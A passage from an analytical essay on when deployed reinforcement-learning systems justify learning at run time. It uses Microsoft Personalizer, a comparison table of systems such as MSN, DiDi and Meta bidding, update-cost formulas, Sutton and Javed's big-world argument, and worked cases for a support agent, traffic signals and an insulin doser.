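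The small firm also couldn't tell whether the system worked. Meta's first test had a margin of error of about ±0.125 percentage points. With a thousandth of the data, the margin would be √1,000, or about 32, times as wide, so a measured gain of 0.17% could mean anything from a 3.8% loss to a 4.1% gain. The small firm would need a thousand weeks to match Meta's precision. Its system would also learn more slowly. In a replay of MSN data, the learned policy overtook the editors after 65,000 decisions, which takes about a minute at a thousand requests a second. Complex, with 35,000 events a day, would need almost two days.

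A system that learns continuously has to keep exploring, which lowers its performance. If 10% of traffic always performs 0.5% worse, overall performance is 0.05% lower, which reduces a gain of 0.17% to 0.12%. If the system explored on all traffic with the same 0.5% loss, the loss would exceed the gain.

Servers are a minor expense compared with skilled staff. *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, the announcement of Microsoft's system, gave a baseline cost of about $0.20 an hour, or $1,750 a year. It reported only about half a dozen known successful contextual bandit applications, which had typically needed both engineers and expert data scientists. A shared service could spread that work over many customers.

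### Microsoft's Personalizer

Microsoft turned the Decision Service into such a product. Agarwal and Langford, two of its developers, wrote in 2017 that clicks on MSN had risen by 26% after the system launched there in January 2016. In May 2017, Microsoft announced a preview of a hosted version, the Custom Decision Service (Microsoft, 2017). According to Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the pilot was successful, and the company released the service as Personalizer.

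Microsoft's *How Personalizer works* explains that a customer's app needed only two kinds of request. A Rank call sent the possible actions and details of the situation, and Personalizer returned one action. A Reward call later sent a score for the result. Personalizer matched the score to the earlier Rank call, retrained the model and put the new version into use. Customers set how long to wait for a reward, how often to explore and how often to update the model. They also had to define the reward themselves, because no hosting company could do that for them.

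Cautious customers could start in "apprentice mode", in which the service always returned the app's usual action and learned by observing, according to Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology*. This protected users, but it couldn't show whether an action the app never took would have done better.

When Personalizer became generally available in 2019, Coll, a Microsoft product marketing manager, wrote that engagement on the Xbox homepage had risen by 40%. Microsoft Research reported that Complex got an average of 30% more clicks than with the editors' order over more than two years. A later company article, *Reinforcement Learning*, put the improvement across Windows, the Edge browser and Xbox at up to 60%, over billions of choices a month. These figures all come from the seller, and the 60% is the best case.

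Even so, Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023 and set 1 October 2026 as the retirement date. Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* confirms that date and lists two other AI services, Anomaly Detector and Metrics Advisor, as retiring the same day. A month after the retirement date, a Microsoft product page still offered Personalizer on pay-as-you-go terms and did not mention its retirement.

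Microsoft's notices give no reason for the retirement, and neither does MSPoweruser's news report, *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services*. The retirement is therefore poor evidence about whether the technology worked or whether enough customers wanted it. Microsoft recommended moving to an open-source version called learning-loop. Customers who do so can keep using this kind of learning, but they have to run it themselves and cover the fixed costs they had shared under the hosted service.

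## When learning at run time is justified

A company that pays for logging, exploration and monitoring should get a benefit that it couldn't get by occasionally retraining a frozen policy. The table compares deployed systems, starting with those whose policies change most often.

| System | What it chooses | Policy changes | Reward and delay | Cost of an error | Incumbent | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
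| DiDi dispatch | Driver for each rider | Every 10 seconds | Fares and idle time, at once | A longer wait | Short-sighted matching | Driver income +1.3% |
| Lyft dispatch | Driver for each rider | Every round of matching | Fares and idle time, at once | A longer wait | Short-sighted matching | 13% fewer requests without a driver |
| MSN front page | Article | Every 5 minutes | Click, within 10 minutes | A missed click | Editors' order | Over 25% more clicks |
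| Cursor Tab | Next edit, or silence | Every 1.5–2 hours | Acceptance, in seconds | A distraction | Previous model | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance |
| Cursor Composer | Code edits | About every 5 hours | User's reaction, usually within an hour | Faulty code | Unstated | 2.28% more edits kept |
| Facebook notifications | Send or drop | Daily | Activity, over hours or days | An annoyed user | Supervised score | Better, no figure |
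| Hotel chain | Average room discount | Daily | Room revenue, by the night of the stay | Lost revenue | Usual pricing | Revenue per room +11.8% |
| BCOOLER | Cooling settings | Daily | Energy used, every 5 minutes | An overheated room | Tuned rules | 9% and 13% less energy |
| HeartSteps | Suggestion or silence | Nightly | Steps, over 30 minutes | A deleted app | None tested | Unknown |
| Alibaba stock | Order sizes | About every 6 weeks | Shortages and storage time, over weeks | Empty shelves | Earlier ordering policy | Stock held 1–2 days less |
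| Meta bidding | Advertising bid | Never | Value of ads won, each minute | Up to millions of dollars | Same formula, old settings | +0.17% |
| VP9 on YouTube | Compression level | Never | Quality and size, after encoding | A poorer picture | Standard rule | 4% fewer bits |

Faster learning isn't associated with larger gains. MSN's large gain came from replacing an order that editors had set by hand, and Meta's small one came from adjusting a formula that was already good. The last column compares each system with its incumbent, so it doesn't show how much any of them gained by continuing to learn.

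### Planning ahead and continuing to learn

Rawat recommends RL only for problems in which current actions alter later states and rewards arrive late, and bandits or supervised prediction for the rest. A company can use this rule to decide whether its system has to plan ahead, but the need to keep learning at run time depends on whether engineers can find a good policy beforehand and how long it will stay good.

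| | A policy found beforehand stays good | It soon stops being good |
|---|---|---|
| Choices don't affect later states | Page layout: test once and keep the winner | News headlines: a bandit that keeps learning |
| Choices affect later states | Video compression: RL in training, then a frozen policy | Dispatch in unusual periods: run-time RL |

A news site may need to learn at run time even though its choice of one headline barely affects the next choice. A video encoder has to plan ahead, but it can stop learning.

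According to course notes from McGill University (2026), an agent in a changing world has to keep adapting only if it can't see which environment it is in. Otherwise, ordinary RL is enough. For example, if the user of the reminder app walks less in winter, a policy that takes the temperature as an input can learn both habits before it is frozen and switch between them afterward. But if the user hurts a knee and no sensor detects it, the inputs look the same as before, and only the missed walks show that the best action has changed.

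### How quickly a policy goes out of date

Suppose that, t days after an update, a policy earns d × t dollars a day less than a fresh one would. If engineers update it every T days, they lose an average of dT/2 dollars a day. If each update costs c dollars, updates cost c/T a day. The total is

daily cost = dT/2 + c/T

This is lowest when its derivative, d/2 − c/T², is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/d)

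For example, a system might make decisions worth $10,000 a day and cost $50 per update. At MSN, a day-old policy got 73% of a fresh one's click rate. If the value of the decisions falls in proportion to the click rate, d is about $2,700, and the best interval between updates is √(100/2,700) = 0.19 days, or about four and a half hours. If the policy lost only 0.1% of its value in a month, d would be 33 cents and the best interval would be 17 days.

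Run-time learning is worth considering when the best interval between updates is shorter than the time engineers need to train, test and release a new version. News meets this condition, but Composer probably doesn't, because programming languages change slowly.

The best action may also differ between people in ways the inputs don't show. HeartSteps learns about each user separately, so it can adapt to someone like Ben, who found prompts irritating. Retraining a shared policy more often wouldn't help such a user.

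### Feedback, volume and mistakes

A system can't adapt faster than its rewards arrive. MSN could update far more often than Facebook's notification system because its rewards arrived sooner. The reward also has to measure what the company wants. Aampe's marketing system got prompt feedback on notification opens and raised them by more than half, but purchases barely increased.

The number of decisions determines whether the learner can find the better action before the answer changes. A standard rule for a reliable comparison of two actions is

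decisions per action = 16σ²/δ²

where δ is the difference between their average rewards and σ² is the variance of a single reward. For the reminder app, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, σ² averages 0.2 and the rule gives 16 × 0.2/0.04 = 80 evenings per action. That is 160 evenings in total, or more than five months. A news site comparing headlines with click rates of 5% and 4% needs about 6,900 readers for each, which takes 14 seconds at 1,000 readers a second. A bandit starts to benefit before it reaches this level of certainty, but an app that learns from only one person will still struggle if that person's habits change every few months.

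A system with few options can learn from less data, as the hotel chain shows. Rawat describes China Lodging Group's system, which chose among average discounts of 10%, 20% and 30%. For each stage of the booking period and level of revenue so far, it kept a running average of the revenue that followed each discount. In a 2015 pilot at five Shanghai hotels, revenue per available room rose by 11.8% compared with a weighted combination of similar hotels. The sample was small, but the result was statistically significant and the chain adopted the system.

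The hotel system also limited the cost of its mistakes. It explored 10% of the time and never moved more than one step from the discount that looked best. BCOOLER explored only settings it predicted to be safe. Neither limit would have been enough at Meta, where even small bidding errors can be very costly.

### Whether something simpler would do

Gazi and colleagues identify two features of problems where RL has succeeded without continued learning. The learner can practise extensively in the real environment or an accurate simulator, and the environment changes little afterwards. Video compression has both features, but neither applies to new headlines. When a problem lacks only data, as at Meta, a short experiment may be enough.

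The gain also has to exceed the cost, and the relevant gain is the improvement over the best simpler alternative:

net benefit = value of decisions × (live learner's gain − simpler policy's gain) − extra costs

Suppose a company's dispatch decisions are worth $100 million a year and its results match those from City I in DiDi's simulation. There, the older live-learning method gained 4.02% over matching by pickup distance, or about $4.0 million a year for this company. Using values learned from historical data gained 2.94%, or about $2.9 million, so live learning would add only $1.1 million, before the extra costs of exploration, monitoring and staff. In City III, the historical values did slightly better than the live method, so live learning would have lost money even if it cost nothing to run.

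MSN comes closest to meeting all these conditions. Its policy went out of date within a day, clicks arrived quickly and in large numbers, and a bad choice did little harm.

### What Rawat's successful deployments share

Rawat's profile of successful deployments overlaps with these conditions. Decisions are frequent and logged in detail, including the probability of each action. The learner controls one narrow part of a system that already works well, so the aim is a small, reliable gain. Mistakes are limited and reversible, ideally with a fallback, and the company can measure the results in an experiment. In live use, gains over the existing system are typically 1% or 2%, compared with tens of percent or more in simulations and replays of old data.

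Learning at run time is harder to justify when decisions are rare, the logs don't record propensities, one mistake could be catastrophic, or a simple rule already captures most of the value. The hardest warning sign to notice is a high offline score for a policy that would create situations missing from the logs. Rawat suggests measuring how much long-run value the existing system misses, and deciding how to evaluate the new one, before building anything.

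The profile includes frozen policies such as Meta's and Alibaba's, so it is better evidence about where RL works than about where learning should continue after deployment. It may also reflect which projects companies choose to publish. Suppose large firms try 60 projects, small firms try 20, and a quarter succeed in each group. If firms publish only their successes, 15 of the 20 published cases come from large firms, and size looks like an advantage even though the success rates are equal.

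Nearly all of Rawat's cases come from a few very large companies. The fixed costs of running a learner are a good reason to expect this, but publication bias could also produce it. Similarly, strong incumbent systems may be common among the successes only because large companies have already optimised their systems. Researchers would need records of abandoned projects to separate these explanations.

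### The argument that agents should never stop learning

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on RL, thinks the field has gone wrong by freezing its models. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that in July 2026 Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly as much power as a human brain uses.

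In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders base their case for learning at run time on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), a summary of an earlier talk by Javed, adds that for many problems an agent therefore can't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. It has to use an approximation, and the best one depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

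For example, suppose the true relationship is y = x², but an agent can store only a straight line. Near x = 1, the best line is y = 2x − 1, and near x = 3, it is y = 6x − 9. An agent that learned the first line and then moved to x = 3 would predict 5 instead of 9, even though the world had not changed. It has to keep learning because it is too small to store the whole curve.

Sutton and Javed don't think a simulator can replace learning at run time, because it will leave out details such as the wear in a particular robot's motors. People then have to notice and fix each error. Sutton and Javed would rather let the agent learn its own model of the world and correct it from experience. They accept training a model before release, but want it to keep learning afterward.

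Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their agent is a program running inside its own environment, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. In this setting, an agent of any size does worse if it stops learning. However, the agent's goal is to keep finding new things to learn, and its score depends on how much continued learning reduces its prediction errors compared with a version that has stopped. The result follows largely from this choice of goal, so it doesn't show that a frozen policy does badly at an ordinary task.

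### Retraining, memory and longer context

One argument against learning at run time is that engineers can retrain a model on a schedule instead. Javed accepts that Cursor's models learn continually, but objects that the company pools data from all its users, so a programmer who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's preferences.

Pooling also avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which training a large network on a single new example damages what it learned earlier. Sutton believes the right algorithm can solve this by giving each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely move, and by regularly adding new units with random weights. But Javed says that developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these methods, and Sutton has acknowledged that most existing algorithms can't learn continually, according to NUS News'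 *Experience beats knowledge*. In the experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, deep nonlinear networks had difficulty adapting continually. Even if the founders are right about the long-term goal, most companies can't yet safely update a large model after every interaction.

Another reply is that a frozen model can adapt through saved notes or a longer context. In *Richard Sutton*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that models already change their approach partway through a maths problem. Javed agrees that context can help, but thinks the weights must be able to change too. His example is people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and, over two or three years, learn to walk again by watching their feet.

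Just-in-time RL supports the case for memory because it learned from rewards without changing the model's weights. But it could choose only among actions the model already proposed, so it doesn't show that memory can produce a new skill like the one in Javed's example.

Sutton and the RL researcher David Silver also predict that learning from experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data", as quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*. That could happen without run-time learning. Beam, a language model from October 2026, used more computing time for RL than for pre-training, and it gained all of its RL experience before release.

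The big world hypothesis is a good reason to expect that some part of a system will always need updating. It doesn't determine whether the update should come after each decision, overnight or in the next model, or whether it should change the weights, and it doesn't account for the harm mistakes can do. Sutton acknowledges that people keep a language model's knowledge correct by checking it and then freezing it, and says Oak Lab's biggest ambition is to keep a constantly learning mind coherent.

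A long trial could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign workplaces to four versions of the same assistant, each given the same amount of computing: one frozen, one frozen but with a memory, one retrained every night, and one that learns after each task. After six months, they would test each version on new tasks from its own workplace, and on old tasks to detect forgetting. If Sutton and Javed are right, the lead of the version that learns after each task should grow with time, especially in unusual workplaces, and persist as the underlying models get larger. If memory is enough, the frozen version with a memory should do about as well.

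### A support agent, a traffic signal and an insulin doser

The conditions give different answers for three systems that a company might want to build. The judgements and figures below are illustrative.

| Condition | Customer-support agent | Traffic signals | Insulin doser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action changes quickly or differs by person | Mostly when company rules change | Yes, but detectors show most changes | Yes, and sensors miss some causes |
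| Prompt, measurable reward | Often not | Yes | Partly, because insulin acts for hours |
| Many decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited, reversible errors | Only for some choices | Yes, with separate safety equipment | No |
| Simulation and logs fall short | Partly | Rarely | Partly |
| Gain exceeds running cost | For narrow choices | Doubtful | Unlikely, given the risk |
| Simpler alternative | Frozen model that reads current documents | Rule based on queues | Personal dosing formula |

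A support agent built on a language model mainly has to keep up with prices and refund rules, which it can read from current documents without learning from rewards. Its most convenient reward, customer satisfaction, is also unreliable. In Kongsilp's simulated customer-service test, most of the attempts the system learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for.

A bandit might still help with a narrow choice, such as when to pass a conversation to a person. The reward could be whether the customer goes a week without contacting the company again. Suppose 20% of customers come back under one rule and 22% under another. By the formula above, detecting that difference takes about 6,600 conversations per rule, or just under a week of data for a company with 2,000 conversations a day. Results take another week to arrive, so updating the rule weekly would lose little compared with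 updating it after every conversation.

Traffic signals have to account for later states, because cars released from one junction soon join the queue at the next, but a fixed rule can do this. Max-pressure control, for example, gives the green light to the direction where the waiting queue most exceeds the queue on the road beyond. If 12 cars are waiting to go north and 10 are queuing on the road beyond, the difference is 2. If 8 are waiting to go east and only 1 is queuing on the road beyond, the difference is 7, so the eastbound cars go first.

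A traffic-signal rule based on queue lengths responds to a football match or a closed lane as soon as the queues change, without learning. If the city wants better control, it can train a policy in a traffic simulator, freeze it and retrain it when the road layout changes. Run-time RL would be worth testing only if the retrained policy kept failing in ways that the city couldn't explain from the detector data.

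An insulin doser has the strongest case for personal adaptation and the weakest case for exploration. People respond differently to insulin, and their responses change with illness and exercise. A simple formula for a dose at mealtime is

dose = carbohydrate/carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target)/correction factor − insulin still active

Suppose someone who needs one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate eats 60 grams. Their glucose is 200 mg/dL, their target is 110, each unit lowers glucose by 45, and no earlier insulin is still active. They need 6 units for the carbohydrate and 2 to bring their glucose down to the target, for a total of 8. If a learner explored by giving 25% more, the two extra units could not be removed once injected, and they would lower glucose by another 90 mg/dL, from the target of 110 to a life-threatening 20.

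The safer alternative is to keep the formula and adjust its ratio and correction factor slowly, using ordinary glucose records instead of experimental doses. A clinician could approve each change, or regulators could authorise a narrow range in advance.
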